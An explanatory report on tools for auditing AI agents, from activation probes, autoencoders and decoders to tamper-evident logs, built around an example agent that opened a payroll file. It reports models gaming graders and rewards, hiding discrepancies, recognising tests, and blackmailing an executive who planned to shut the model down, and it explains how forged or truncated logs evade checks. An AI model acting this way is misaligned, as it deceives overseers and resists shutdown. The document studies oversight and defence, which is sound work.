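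Researchers could partly solve this problem by looking for statements that the model knows to be false. This avoids the question of motive, but they would still have to establish what the model believes. They could also label runs using the chain of thought, but this would label as honest any deception the model didn't write down, and those are the cases where a reviewer most needs a probe.

The most practical reply is to label actions. *hacktrace* trains its monitor on whether each run showed an attempted or successful shortcut, and AgentDojo's labels likewise record whether the agent carried out the planted instructions. Some work before *hacktrace* labelled runs by whether they came from a model trained to cheat, which risks producing a probe that recognises the model instead of the cheating. A reviewer can confirm that Dana's agent opened the payroll and that the task didn't require it,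 but has no comparable way to confirm that the agent was snooping.

Even very accurate predictions don't show that a probe has found a hidden motive. Gao points out that a model's activations are a fixed function of the text it has received, so a reader with unlimited time and ability could in principle work out everything they contain from the same text. Real readers have limits, though, and a probe may extract useful information much more easily.

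### A topic instead of the behaviour

A probe may respond to something that merely accompanies the behaviour in its training data. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small model's lies about geography, and the probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. It may have found a general sign of lying, but *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may instead have detected the form of the sentences, because the lies in all three subjects followed the same template.

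In production, probes are most likely to confuse a dangerous request with a harmless one on the same subject. Google DeepMind's selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. Anthropic's probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than its text classifiers did. But Flash, which reads the text, flagged 14% of the same harmless cybersecurity questions, about twice the rate of Google DeepMind's probe.

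Developers can include such harmless lookalikes in the training data, as Google DeepMind did. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, recommend a separate probe for each kind of deception an organisation is worried about. A single universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over their baseline, while choosing the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. The 0.108 figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the best probes after seeing the results, but tests on synthetic data suggested similar gains are possible when the type of deception is known in advance.

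Running many probes at once is feasible. *GateWatch* (2026) describes compact monitors designed for this and a stress test that ran 1,000 of them simultaneously. But each additional probe adds another chance of a false alarm, and what a conventional probe responds to is hard to determine because its weights are spread over thousands of activations. In one comparison in the paper, the best conventional probe was more accurate than the new monitors but provided no readable rule for its decisions.

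### Access to the model

Dana can read her agent's transcript, but she needs access to the model's activations to run a probe. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet normally keep its weights, the numbers that define it, private. Those companies can run probes themselves, as Anthropic and Google do, and anyone can run them on a model with published weights.

Someone with the model's weights can also recompute its activations after a run, but needs the exact text the model received. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) warns that if the reconstructed prompt differs from the original, an apparent signal may be an artefact of the reconstruction. A transcript that has lost its original text through compaction may therefore be useless for this purpose.

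The alternative is to save the activations during the run. If one layer produces 4,096 numbers per token and each takes two bytes, ten million tokens would fill about 82 gigabytes. Saving only the probe's four-byte score for each token would take about 40 megabytes, and a reviewer could use the scores to find the passages worth reading. But Dana couldn't recalculate them. She would have to trust that the provider ran the stated probe on the model that did her work and reported every score.

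## Can a model's internal activity be explained in words a reviewer can trust?

A probe tests for one property, which someone has to choose before training it. A reviewer who doesn't know why Dana's agent opened the payroll would rather read a description of what the model was representing at that moment. Several tools now translate activations into words. The more freely a tool can describe an activation, the more easily it can produce a description that is convincing but wrong.

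### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because a model uses the same numbers for many concepts. Researchers commonly assume that each concept corresponds to a pattern across all the numbers, which they call a feature, and that only a few features are active at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of these patterns, then rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. A common version minimises:

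loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Here h is the activation, ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and each f is the non-negative strength of one feature. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes every feature in use, with weight λ, so training pushes most of the strengths to zero.

Take the three activations from Dana's payroll call, (1.2, −0.6, 1.0). Suppose the autoencoder has learned the pattern (0.6, 0, 0.8), which appears in text about salaries, and (0.6, −0.8, 0), which appears when a model is looking for a file. It could use them at strengths 1.3 and 0.7:

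1.3 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 0.7 × (0.6, −0.8, 0) = (1.2, −0.56, 1.04)

That is close to the original, and the reviewer sees "salaries, 1.3" and "looking for a file, 0.7" instead of three meaningless numbers. A person or a model writes each label by reading the passages where the feature is strongest and working out what they have in common. To test a label, researchers strengthen or suppress the feature during a run and check whether the model's behaviour changes in the way the label implies.

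A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations closely and still miss features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* on artificial data, where they knew the true features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Sparse autoencoders may do better or worse on real activations, but this can't be checked in the same way because the true features aren't known.

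In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that simpler methods could match autoencoders at tasks such as spotting poor-quality data.

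The DeepMind team could train a probe because it knew in advance what it was looking for. Anthropic has since used features in a more open-ended search for problems. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a pipeline that flagged training transcripts in which a feature was unusually strong. The pipeline found episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security.

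But autoencoders can miss things in open-ended searches too. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), an AI agent investigated a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. The model had habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. The autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the model's motive, and it did not reliably help the agent find the root cause.

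### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't show which of them led to the output. An attribution graph estimates this for one output at a time. A program takes each active feature and calculates roughly how much it contributed to later features and to the output:

contribution of A to B ≈ strength of A × change in B for a small change in A

The program then drops the weak links, and the reviewer sees a graph running from the input to the output. Researchers can test a link by suppressing the earlier feature and running the model again. Each graph covers only one output in one context, and it can't include a concept the autoencoder has no feature for.

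Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used one to investigate possible deception. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

In the graph, features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the question, before it called the tool. They contributed more to the final answer than a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output. So the model had apparently worked out the answer itself and relied on that. A separate method, which describes activations in prose, produced references to deception only at the answer, not at the words leading up to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned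 to deceive anyone. Their reading is more innocent than the transcript alone would suggest, but the graph doesn't explain why the model failed to tell the user about the discrepancy.

### Activation decoders

An activation decoder is a language model trained to describe another model's activations or answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built general-purpose decoders. Their oracle receives a prompt with placeholder tokens, followed by a question. The software rescales the other model's activations and adds them at the placeholders, and the oracle replies in ordinary English. A reviewer could insert the activations from Dana's payroll call and ask, "What is the model looking for?"

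The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the activations. The researchers then tested them on three tasks in which models kept secrets. In one, each of 20 models gave hints about a word it had learned never to say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On a task with hidden instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. Methods that used only the model's text did better than the oracle on one of the three tasks.

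A correct answer may not show that the oracle read anything beyond the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding words from the activations and answer from those, in which case a reviewer would learn nothing that wasn't already in the transcript. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found signs that decoders draw on their own knowledge instead of the activations. Neither explanation easily accounts for the secret-word results, because the word wasn't in the prompt and differed from model to model.

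The question can also give the answer away. If a reviewer asks whether the model was curious about salaries, an oracle can produce a plausible yes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this with a natural language autoencoder, which takes no question. It has two parts, both built from copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
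2. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to recreate the activation.

Training minimises the squared difference between the original and the recreated activation. The first term of the sparse autoencoder's objective is the same, except that here English text replaces the list of features. The finished versions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

That objective does not require the text to be true, or even readable. To make the text readable, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

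The researchers tested the explanations by editing them. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the poems came out garbled. The test shows that the explanation captured something the model was using, but not that every sentence in the explanation was right.

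### Words the model is poised to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took a more mechanical approach in July. Their Jacobian lens reads an activation as a ranked list of words that it makes the model more likely to say, either now or later. To build it, they measured how small changes at each layer affect the model's final layer, then averaged the results over a thousand prompts. The average is a table of numbers, J, for each layer. For an activation h, the lens calculates:

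word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

W is the model's last step, which turns activations into a score for each token. The other two operations rescale the numbers so that the scores add up to 1. Averaging over many prompts identifies what an activation tends to make the model say across contexts.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

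The J-space is the part of an activation that a small number of these word patterns can express. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in activations, but it has a disproportionate effect on what the model reports and on its reasoning. In two further experiments, the researchers split the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest, then swapped each part separately:

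| What they swapped | New concept among the model's top five outputs | Reasoning question got the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| The word pattern from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Everything else | 5% | 28% |

Most of the 28% also depended on the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed, it fell to 6%.

Other behaviour bypasses the J-space. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the pattern for Spanish with the one for French. The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in Spanish. According to Anthropic's plain-language account, most of what a language model does, including using correct grammar and recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful habit might also bypass it if training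 had reinforced the habit enough.

The lens can also show only concepts that have a single-token name, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It doesn't show how the words relate, which matters a lot if the list contains "salary", "director" and "avoid". Some lists make no sense, and the first third of the model's layers yields almost nothing. Gurnee and colleagues consider the lens useful for flagging transcripts but not sufficient for monitoring.

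Anthropic published comments from outside experts alongside the paper, as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They include a partial replication by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind on a model with published weights. Dehaene and Naccache, who study consciousness in the brain, are enthusiastic about the lens as a way to read covert thoughts. They also note that people often give fictitious accounts of their own mental processes, and that earlier work found a model's description of how it adds numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. A list of the words a model is poised to say may be unreliable in the same way.

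### Internal evidence in safety assessments

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) was the company's first to use tools of this kind. One concern was that the model could often tell when it was being tested, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes the finding that features related to evaluations became active more often as training went on.

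Gurnee and colleagues later tested whether this recognition affected what Sonnet 4.5 did. In a fictional scenario, the model could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. It never attempted this in 180 runs. The researchers then suppressed the patterns for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The model now wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. So the earlier absence of blackmail had depended partly on the model recognising the test. Suppressing more than two dozen patterns may also have disturbed its reasoning in other ways. Even with these patterns suppressed, the model refused in 93% of runs, often on ethical grounds.

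Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their verbaliser on 50 random tokens from each Opus 4.6 transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation indicated awareness of being tested. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. They flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary programming work, both conversations about designing evaluations. The percentages are useful for comparing evaluations but don't measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested.

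Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview describes a case where a decoder made an incident look more serious. During training, the model broke an instruction and labelled its work as compliant. From the transcript alone, this could have been carelessness. The decoder's explanations of the model's internal activity included reasoning about a grader and described the label as a way to mislead it, which points to deception.

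The model had written none of this reasoning down, so there was nothing to check the explanations against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found support for this kind of reading in a simpler test on Opus 4.6. The user asked for an odd number, but the system's instructions rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the decoder's explanation and altered the activations to match, the model gave more odd answers than it did after a random alteration. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

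### Invented details and missing thoughts

Decoders sometimes make things up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their explanations' claims about the input text, which can be verified by reading it. A substantial share were false, and that share did not shrink with training. The explanations were usually right about the general theme but less reliable on names and quotations. For example, the explanation of one passage about Korean historical records named a specific source that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

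Reviewers can't repeat those checks for claims about what the model was thinking. Dana can use the transcript to check whether her agent was reading a spreadsheet, but not whether it was curious about the director's pay. The explanation will be equally fluent about both.

An explanation that leaves something out is even harder to interpret. In the blackmail test on Opus 4.6, the decoder's explanations showed less awareness of being tested than the model's own writing did, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens. But even the explanations from right next to the passages where the model said it was in a test didn't mention one. In the audit of the model with the chocolate habit, a decoder trained on a middle layer detected the hidden motive, while decoders trained on a later layer did not.

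Suppose a tool reports snooping in 20% of the cases where an agent was snooping and 4% of the cases where it wasn't. In 1,000 cases like Dana's, of which 100 involve snooping, it would report snooping in 20 of those 100 and in 36 of the other 900. At these invented rates, a report is worth following up because it raises the chance of snooping from 10% to about 36%. The absence of a report is almost no evidence that the agent wasn't snooping, since it lowers the chance only to about 8.5%.

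A second tool that agrees with the first may add little evidence if both read the same activations, because they can make the same mistakes, just as two judges reading the same transcript can. Evidence from outside the model is more valuable and can make even an unreliable explanation useful.

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The decoder's explanations kept referring to Russian well before the model wrote any, as if the user were a Russian speaker. One message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced vodka with champagne. The explanations led them to suspect that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer. They didn't have to trust the explanations, because they could search the training data, where they found such examples.

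The compute needed for decoding limits how much of a long run a reviewer can examine this way. The natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation it explains, so explaining all 13 million tokens of the research run that Transect condensed would take 6.5 billion tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. The Jacobian lens needs far less compute, but someone still has to read its lists. Dana's reviewer would apply either tool to just the payroll call and the steps around it, which is possible only if the log shows that the call took place.

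## What does a cryptographic log prove?

Tom can use the hash of Dana's finished transcript to detect later changes to it. But some agents run for days, and the full transcript can't be hashed until the run ends. So many logging systems link each entry to the previous one as they write it.

### A chain of four entries

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the previous entry. The table shows four entries from Dana's run, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

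| Entry | Recorded action | Hash of the previous entry | This entry's own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `list_files` on `finance` | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | `read_file` on `payroll_2025.csv` | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | `read_file` on `invoices_2025.csv` | b94a | 25f0 |
| 4 | `send_email` to Tom | 25f0 | e83d |

An entry's own hash covers both its action and the previous hash:

hash of entry 2 = H(7c1e, `read_file` on `payroll_2025.csv`) = b94a

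H is a public hash function, such as SHA-256. To check the log, a program recalculates each entry's hash and compares it with the hash stored in the next entry.

Suppose someone changes the filename in entry 2 to `suppliers_2025.csv`. The entry's recalculated hash is 41d7, but entry 3 still contains b94a, so the check fails at that link. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 would also break a link. But someone could edit or delete entry 4 and every check would still pass, because no later entry contains its hash.

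A forger who can rewrite the whole log can defeat the other checks. After changing entry 2, the forger puts its new hash, 41d7, into entry 3. This changes entry 3's hash, which the forger then puts into entry 4. Calculating the hashes requires no secret key, so the forger can produce a valid chain that contains a false entry. Digital signatures would stop an outsider from doing this, but not the operator, who holds the private key and can sign the new entries.

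The remedy is an anchor, a hash of the log held by someone the log's writer doesn't control. If the harness sends e83d to the charity's accountant right after the run, the accountant can detect the rewritten log because it ends in a different hash. To avoid detection, the forger would need different entries that produce the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find them for SHA-256.

An anchor protects only the entries that came before it. If the accountant had received the hash 25f0 after entry 3, the operator could still rewrite entry 4. The accountant also needs a copy of the log to compare with the anchor, since nobody can reconstruct the entries from a hash. If the operator destroys the log, the anchor is evidence that a log existed but not of what it contained.

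### When an intruder takes over the machine

An intruder may take over an honest operator's computer partway through a run and want to erase the evidence. Anchoring every entry immediately would limit the damage, but it requires a constant connection to the outside party. Forward security protects the earlier entries without one.

Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit the cryptographers Bellare and Yee with first defining this property for logs. The first version of Bellare and Yee's *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001) dates from 1998. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a method that needs little computation. It works roughly like this, as their earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, explains:

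1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret key, A₁.
2. The logging machine writes entry 1 and uses A₁ to calculate a tag for the chain up to that point. Nobody can produce the right tag without the key.
3. It calculates the next key, A₂ = H(A₁), and erases A₁.
4. It tags entry 2 with A₂, calculates A₃ = H(A₂), erases A₂, and continues in the same way.

An intruder who breaks in just after entry 3 finds A₄ on the machine and can use it, and the keys derived from it, to forge entry 4 and everything after it. To change entry 2 undetected, the intruder would need A₂, which the machine has erased and which can't be computed from A₄ because the hash can't be reversed. The trusted machine still has A₁, so it can recalculate A₂ and check entry 2's tag. The scheme also encrypts each entry with a key derived from that entry's A, so the intruder can't read earlier entries.

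Schneier and Kelsey point out that no security measure can protect log entries written after an intruder takes over a machine, because the machine then writes whatever the intruder wants. Cryptography also can't stop the intruder from deleting the log, but can only reveal the deletion when the machine next communicates with the trusted one.

Ma and Tsudik describe how an intruder can still delete just the newest entries, which are likely to be the ones that recorded the break-in. The remaining tags are all valid, so the trusted machine can't detect the deletion unless it has a record of how many entries to expect. A closing entry solves this for a finished log, but not for one still in use. Ma and Tsudik propose folding every tag into a single combined tag and erasing the individual ones. If the intruder then removes the last few entries, the combined tag no longer matches the remaining entries,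 and the intruder has no earlier version of it to restore.

A reviewer who checks only the latest tag can miss changes to older entries, because an intruder who has the current key can produce a valid latest tag. The trusted machine can catch these changes by checking every entry's tag.

All of this assumes the machine was trustworthy at the start. An operator who secretly kept a copy of A₁ could recalculate every tag, so forward security is little help to a reviewer who distrusts the operator.

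### Proving one entry out of many

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, make the opposite assumption, that whoever keeps the log may be dishonest from the beginning. Outside auditors hold the anchors and demand proofs. A hash chain makes those proofs large because the auditor has to follow it link by link. They estimate that proving one event is present in a log of 80 million could take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, while their own prototype needs 3 kilobytes.

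The saving comes from a Merkle tree, in which a program hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs until only one is left. Suppose Dana's log has grown to eight entries:

```
                     root
             /                 \
         h1234                 h5678
        /     \               /     \
     h12       h34         h56       h78
    /   \     /   \       /   \     /   \
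   h1   h2   h3   h4     h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The accountant holds only the root. To prove that the payroll call is in the log, the operator supplies entry 2 and three hashes: h1, h34 and h5678. The accountant then calculates:

- h2 = H(entry 2)
- h12 = H(h1, h2)
- h1234 = H(h12, h34)
- root = H(h1234, h5678)

If the result matches the anchored root, entry 2 was in the log at that position. The accountant doesn't need to see any of the other seven entries. Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the proof.

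Certificate Transparency uses trees of this kind for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies a second type of proof, which shows that entries have been added to a log without changing or removing earlier ones. Suppose the accountant received h1234 as an anchor when the log had four entries, and now receives the root for eight. The operator supplies h5678. If hashing h1234 with h5678 gives the new root, the first four entries haven't changed.

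An operator could still keep two logs. The log shown to Dana might include the payroll call, while the log shown to the charity's trustees has a harmless file in its place. Each log has its own root, and its proofs are all valid against that root. Neither Dana nor the trustees can detect this alone, but they will if they compare roots for the same number of entries.

Laurie and colleagues warn that a log can defeat their auditing methods by showing different views to different readers, so people who use one have to treat it as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach propose that everyone who receives a root pass it to auditors, who compare the roots they receive. The operator could instead publish each root somewhere that all readers see the same version. At least one auditor has to be honest, and somebody has to compare the roots. If the operator knows that nobody will check an entry,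 it can change that entry without being caught.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine a hash chain, Merkle trees and anchors in a prototype for recording agents. Each tool call or similar action becomes an event with eight fields. For Dana's payroll call, they might contain:

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
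| Intent | The tool and arguments the model proposed | `read_file` on `payroll_2025.csv` |
| Policy evaluation | Which automatic checks ran, and their verdicts | File policy, version 3: allowed |
| Human approval | Who approved the action, when, and what they saw | None |
| Execution | What ran, with its exact parameters | A read of that file |
| Effects | The result, change or error | Fourteen rows returned |
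| Context provenance | The sources and earlier outputs the agent used, and the environment | The list of files in `finance`; live system |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software and tools | Hash of the installed version |
| Delegation provenance | Which agent asked for the action, and with what authority | None |

With these fields, a reviewer could determine whether the run followed the charity's rule that the director must approve any access to the payroll, which they couldn't determine from the span tree of the same run.

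The recorder keeps the full contents of an event separate from a short record of it. The record holds the event's number, the tool's name, the time, a hash of the contents and the hash of the previous record. After every 100 events, a period called an epoch, the program builds a Merkle tree over the records. It then combines the tree's root M with the previous epoch's result:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

This links the epochs the way a hash chain links entries, so a missing epoch leaves a visible gap. The program records only R on a public blockchain, a ledger kept jointly by many computers, so none of the event's contents become public.

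### Showing an auditor one event

An auditor who needs to check the email to Tom has no reason to see fourteen people's salaries. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the contents of each event with a different key. It derives a key for each epoch from a master secret, and a key for each event from that epoch's key. Someone with an event key can't work back to the epoch key or the master secret.

The operator hands over the key for the email event. The auditor decrypts the contents, checks that they match the hash in the event's record, and uses a Merkle proof to check that record against the anchored R. The key works only for that event. Without a key, the auditor can still confirm that a record exists and hasn't changed, but can't see what the event contained.

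Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on a cooperative audit. Someone who obtains an epoch key, for instance through a court order, can read every event in that epoch. The tool names and times are also unencrypted. Anyone who sees a plain hash of predictable contents can hash likely contents and look for a match, unless the recorder has mixed in random data.

### Costs and tamper tests

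In Bindschaedler and colleagues' detailed results, the full system takes about 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) and 512 bytes per event. Plain logging already takes 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, although they write that it adds the full totals. The eight fields account for most of the extra storage. Either delay is negligible next to a tool call that takes a fifth of a second. The last event in an epoch takes longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the program also prepares the anchor, but it could do that in the background.

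Anchoring costs about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheaper network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The researchers measured the computation on a test network and assumed the fees, so the real price will vary. Anchoring the orchestrator's 554 tool calls in the research run Transect analysed would cost less than two cents on the cheaper network. These prices are for anchoring every 100 events, which leaves up to 100 seconds of the log unanchored if an agent produces one event per second. Anchoring every ten events reduces this to ten seconds and raises the price on the cheaper network to about $23 per 100,000 events.

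To test detection, the researchers made four kinds of change to a synthetic log of 10,000 events, each at ten places. A fork is a second version of the history that conflicts with the first from some point onwards.

| Change | Hash chain only | Chain and Merkle trees | With anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
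| Forking the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The hash chain missed one position in ten, the final event, for the same reason that entry 4 was vulnerable in Dana's log. Merkle trees also cover that event because the recorder stores a hash of every event when it seals an epoch. But a forger who controls the machine could also rebuild the trees to produce another consistent history. The fork test shows that only an anchor reveals the forgery.

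These perfect scores follow from the mathematics, so they mainly confirm that the prototype works as designed. They are weaker evidence of how it would perform against a skilled attacker who interferes with its keys or delays its anchors.

The structured fields also made the log easier to search. In a simulated attack, a text search for the relevant automatic check returned 79 matches, one of them correct, while a search of the policy field returned only the correct one. The comparison slightly overstates the recorder's advantage, because the researchers wrote the queries themselves and compared the recorder with very basic logging.

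A log has integrity if its entries haven't changed since someone wrote or anchored them, and it is complete if it contains every event of the relevant kind. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. If an agent acts by a route that bypasses the recorder, the log won't contain that action. Reviewers can use the links between epochs to detect a missing epoch, but not an event that was never recorded in any epoch.

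### Where to lodge the anchor

A blockchain is one of several places to lodge a hash. A timestamp authority is a service that signs a hash together with the date. A transparency log adds the hash to a public Merkle tree and returns a proof that it is there. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare them as follows:

| Anchor | What the reviewer has to trust | What the parties must agree on first | Cost per event |
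|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp authority | The authority | Which authority to use | Low |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | Which log to use | Low |
| Public blockchain | That the network stays available and keeps its history | Nothing | Medium |

They tested only the blockchain, so the ratings come from analysis. They recommend a blockchain for organisations that end up in a dispute without having agreed on a neutral party. For a company's internal audits, they think a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough. Where both sides already accept an auditor, a timestamp authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler.

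The "nothing" in the last row is an overstatement, because a reviewer still has to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, and the operator publishes that separately. If one account submits two different hashes for the same epoch, the first counts and the second is evidence of misconduct. An operator could avoid that rule by using two accounts, so the parties should agree on the account before the agent starts work.

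A timestamp has a similar weakness. It proves that a log existed by a certain date, but an operator could get timestamps for two versions on the same day and later produce whichever it preferred. A public log or blockchain lets anyone who checks see both versions.

Dana's charity could reasonably use a timestamp authority and give its accountant a copy of each timestamp the day it is issued. The accountant would know which version came first and would notice if the timestamps stopped arriving.

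### A log on the user's own computer

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) argues that a person is entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what AI agents do on that person's hardware. The accompanying prototype, PunkGo, puts a small trusted program between the agent and the log. The program checks whether the agent has permission for an action and enough budget left, then records the action. It can also hold certain actions until a person approves them, and it logs both the approval request and the person's answer.

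PunkGo uses a Merkle tree like those in Certificate Transparency rather than a hash chain, because proofs from a tree are much shorter. At 10,000 entries, a proof is 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. Recording an action typically takes less than 1.3 milliseconds, and the prototype can handle about 400 actions per second, which is plenty for one person's agent. Creating proofs is a bottleneck in longer logs because the program loads every stored hash each time, and Zhang had to abandon a test with 100,000 entries.

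The completeness Zhang describes covers only actions that the agent submits to PunkGo and that pass both checks. In one test, an agent tried five times to change things outside its permissions, and PunkGo blocked every attempt but recorded none of them. A reviewer would probably want to know about those attempts, and Zhang notes that PunkGo could be extended to log them.

The agent also carries out commands itself and then reports the results. PunkGo checks that a report has the right format, but not that it is true. Zhang compares this to Certificate Transparency, whose logs record that an authority issued a certificate but do not verify the certificate's contents.

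The design protects the record from the agent but not from someone with full control of the computer, who could stop the program, edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree. Zhang leaves anchoring for later work. If Dana ran PunkGo on her own laptop, she could be fairly confident that her agent hadn't altered the log afterwards, but the charity's trustees would have no assurance that Dana hadn't altered it herself.

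### What each mechanism establishes

| Mechanism | Order of entries | Existence by a date | Authorship by a key | No later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain alone | Yes | No | No | Only if nobody could rewrite everything that follows |
| Merkle tree alone | Yes | No | No | Only if nobody could rebuild the tree |
| Digital signature | Within the signed text | No | Yes | Yes, unless the key's holder signs a new version |
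| Forward-secure tags | Yes | No | Only to a party that shares the first key | Yes, for entries from before a takeover, though the newest may be missing |
| Anchor with another party | For the entries it covers | Yes | No | Yes, from the date of the anchor |

None of these mechanisms establishes that an entry is true or that nothing was left out. If the harness wrote `suppliers_2025.csv` when the agent had opened the payroll file, it could chain, sign and anchor the false entry within seconds, and every later check would pass. If it wrote nothing, the chain would join the entries on either side. To catch either fault, a reviewer needs evidence from outside the harness, such as the file server's list of who opened the payroll file.

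## What does a second, independent record add?

A second writer is a party or process outside the harness's control that keeps its own record of the same run. One example is a file server that lists who opened each file. A reviewer can compare that list with the harness's record and investigate any access to payroll files that appears in only one of them.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on agents that repair software. The title refers to the courtroom rule against accepting a party's own account as proof of what it did. The researchers registered most of their predictions in advance and list the ones that failed.

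### Records with one writer

Dai and colleagues first audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept a log that only grows, and one of those added a checksum calculated by the same software. The other thirteen had nothing of the kind.

A language model read the source code and had to cite a file and line number for each verdict. It found no such record in any of the frameworks, and neither did a model from another company. The human annotators checked only other properties, so this finding rests on the two models. The audit also excluded harnesses without public source code, such as Claude Code.

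The researchers then had aider, a programming harness, keep a hash chain over its own record, and made it falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added an invented statement that every test had passed. As expected, the hash chain verified on all 28 records.

SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, lost entries from its saved record without any interference. It accepts only one tool call per reply, so when GPT-5.5 sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply, requested a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It also dropped calls containing an argument it doesn't accept. In 19 of 28 runs, the saved record lacked tool calls the model had made. In total, 37 of 412 calls were missing.

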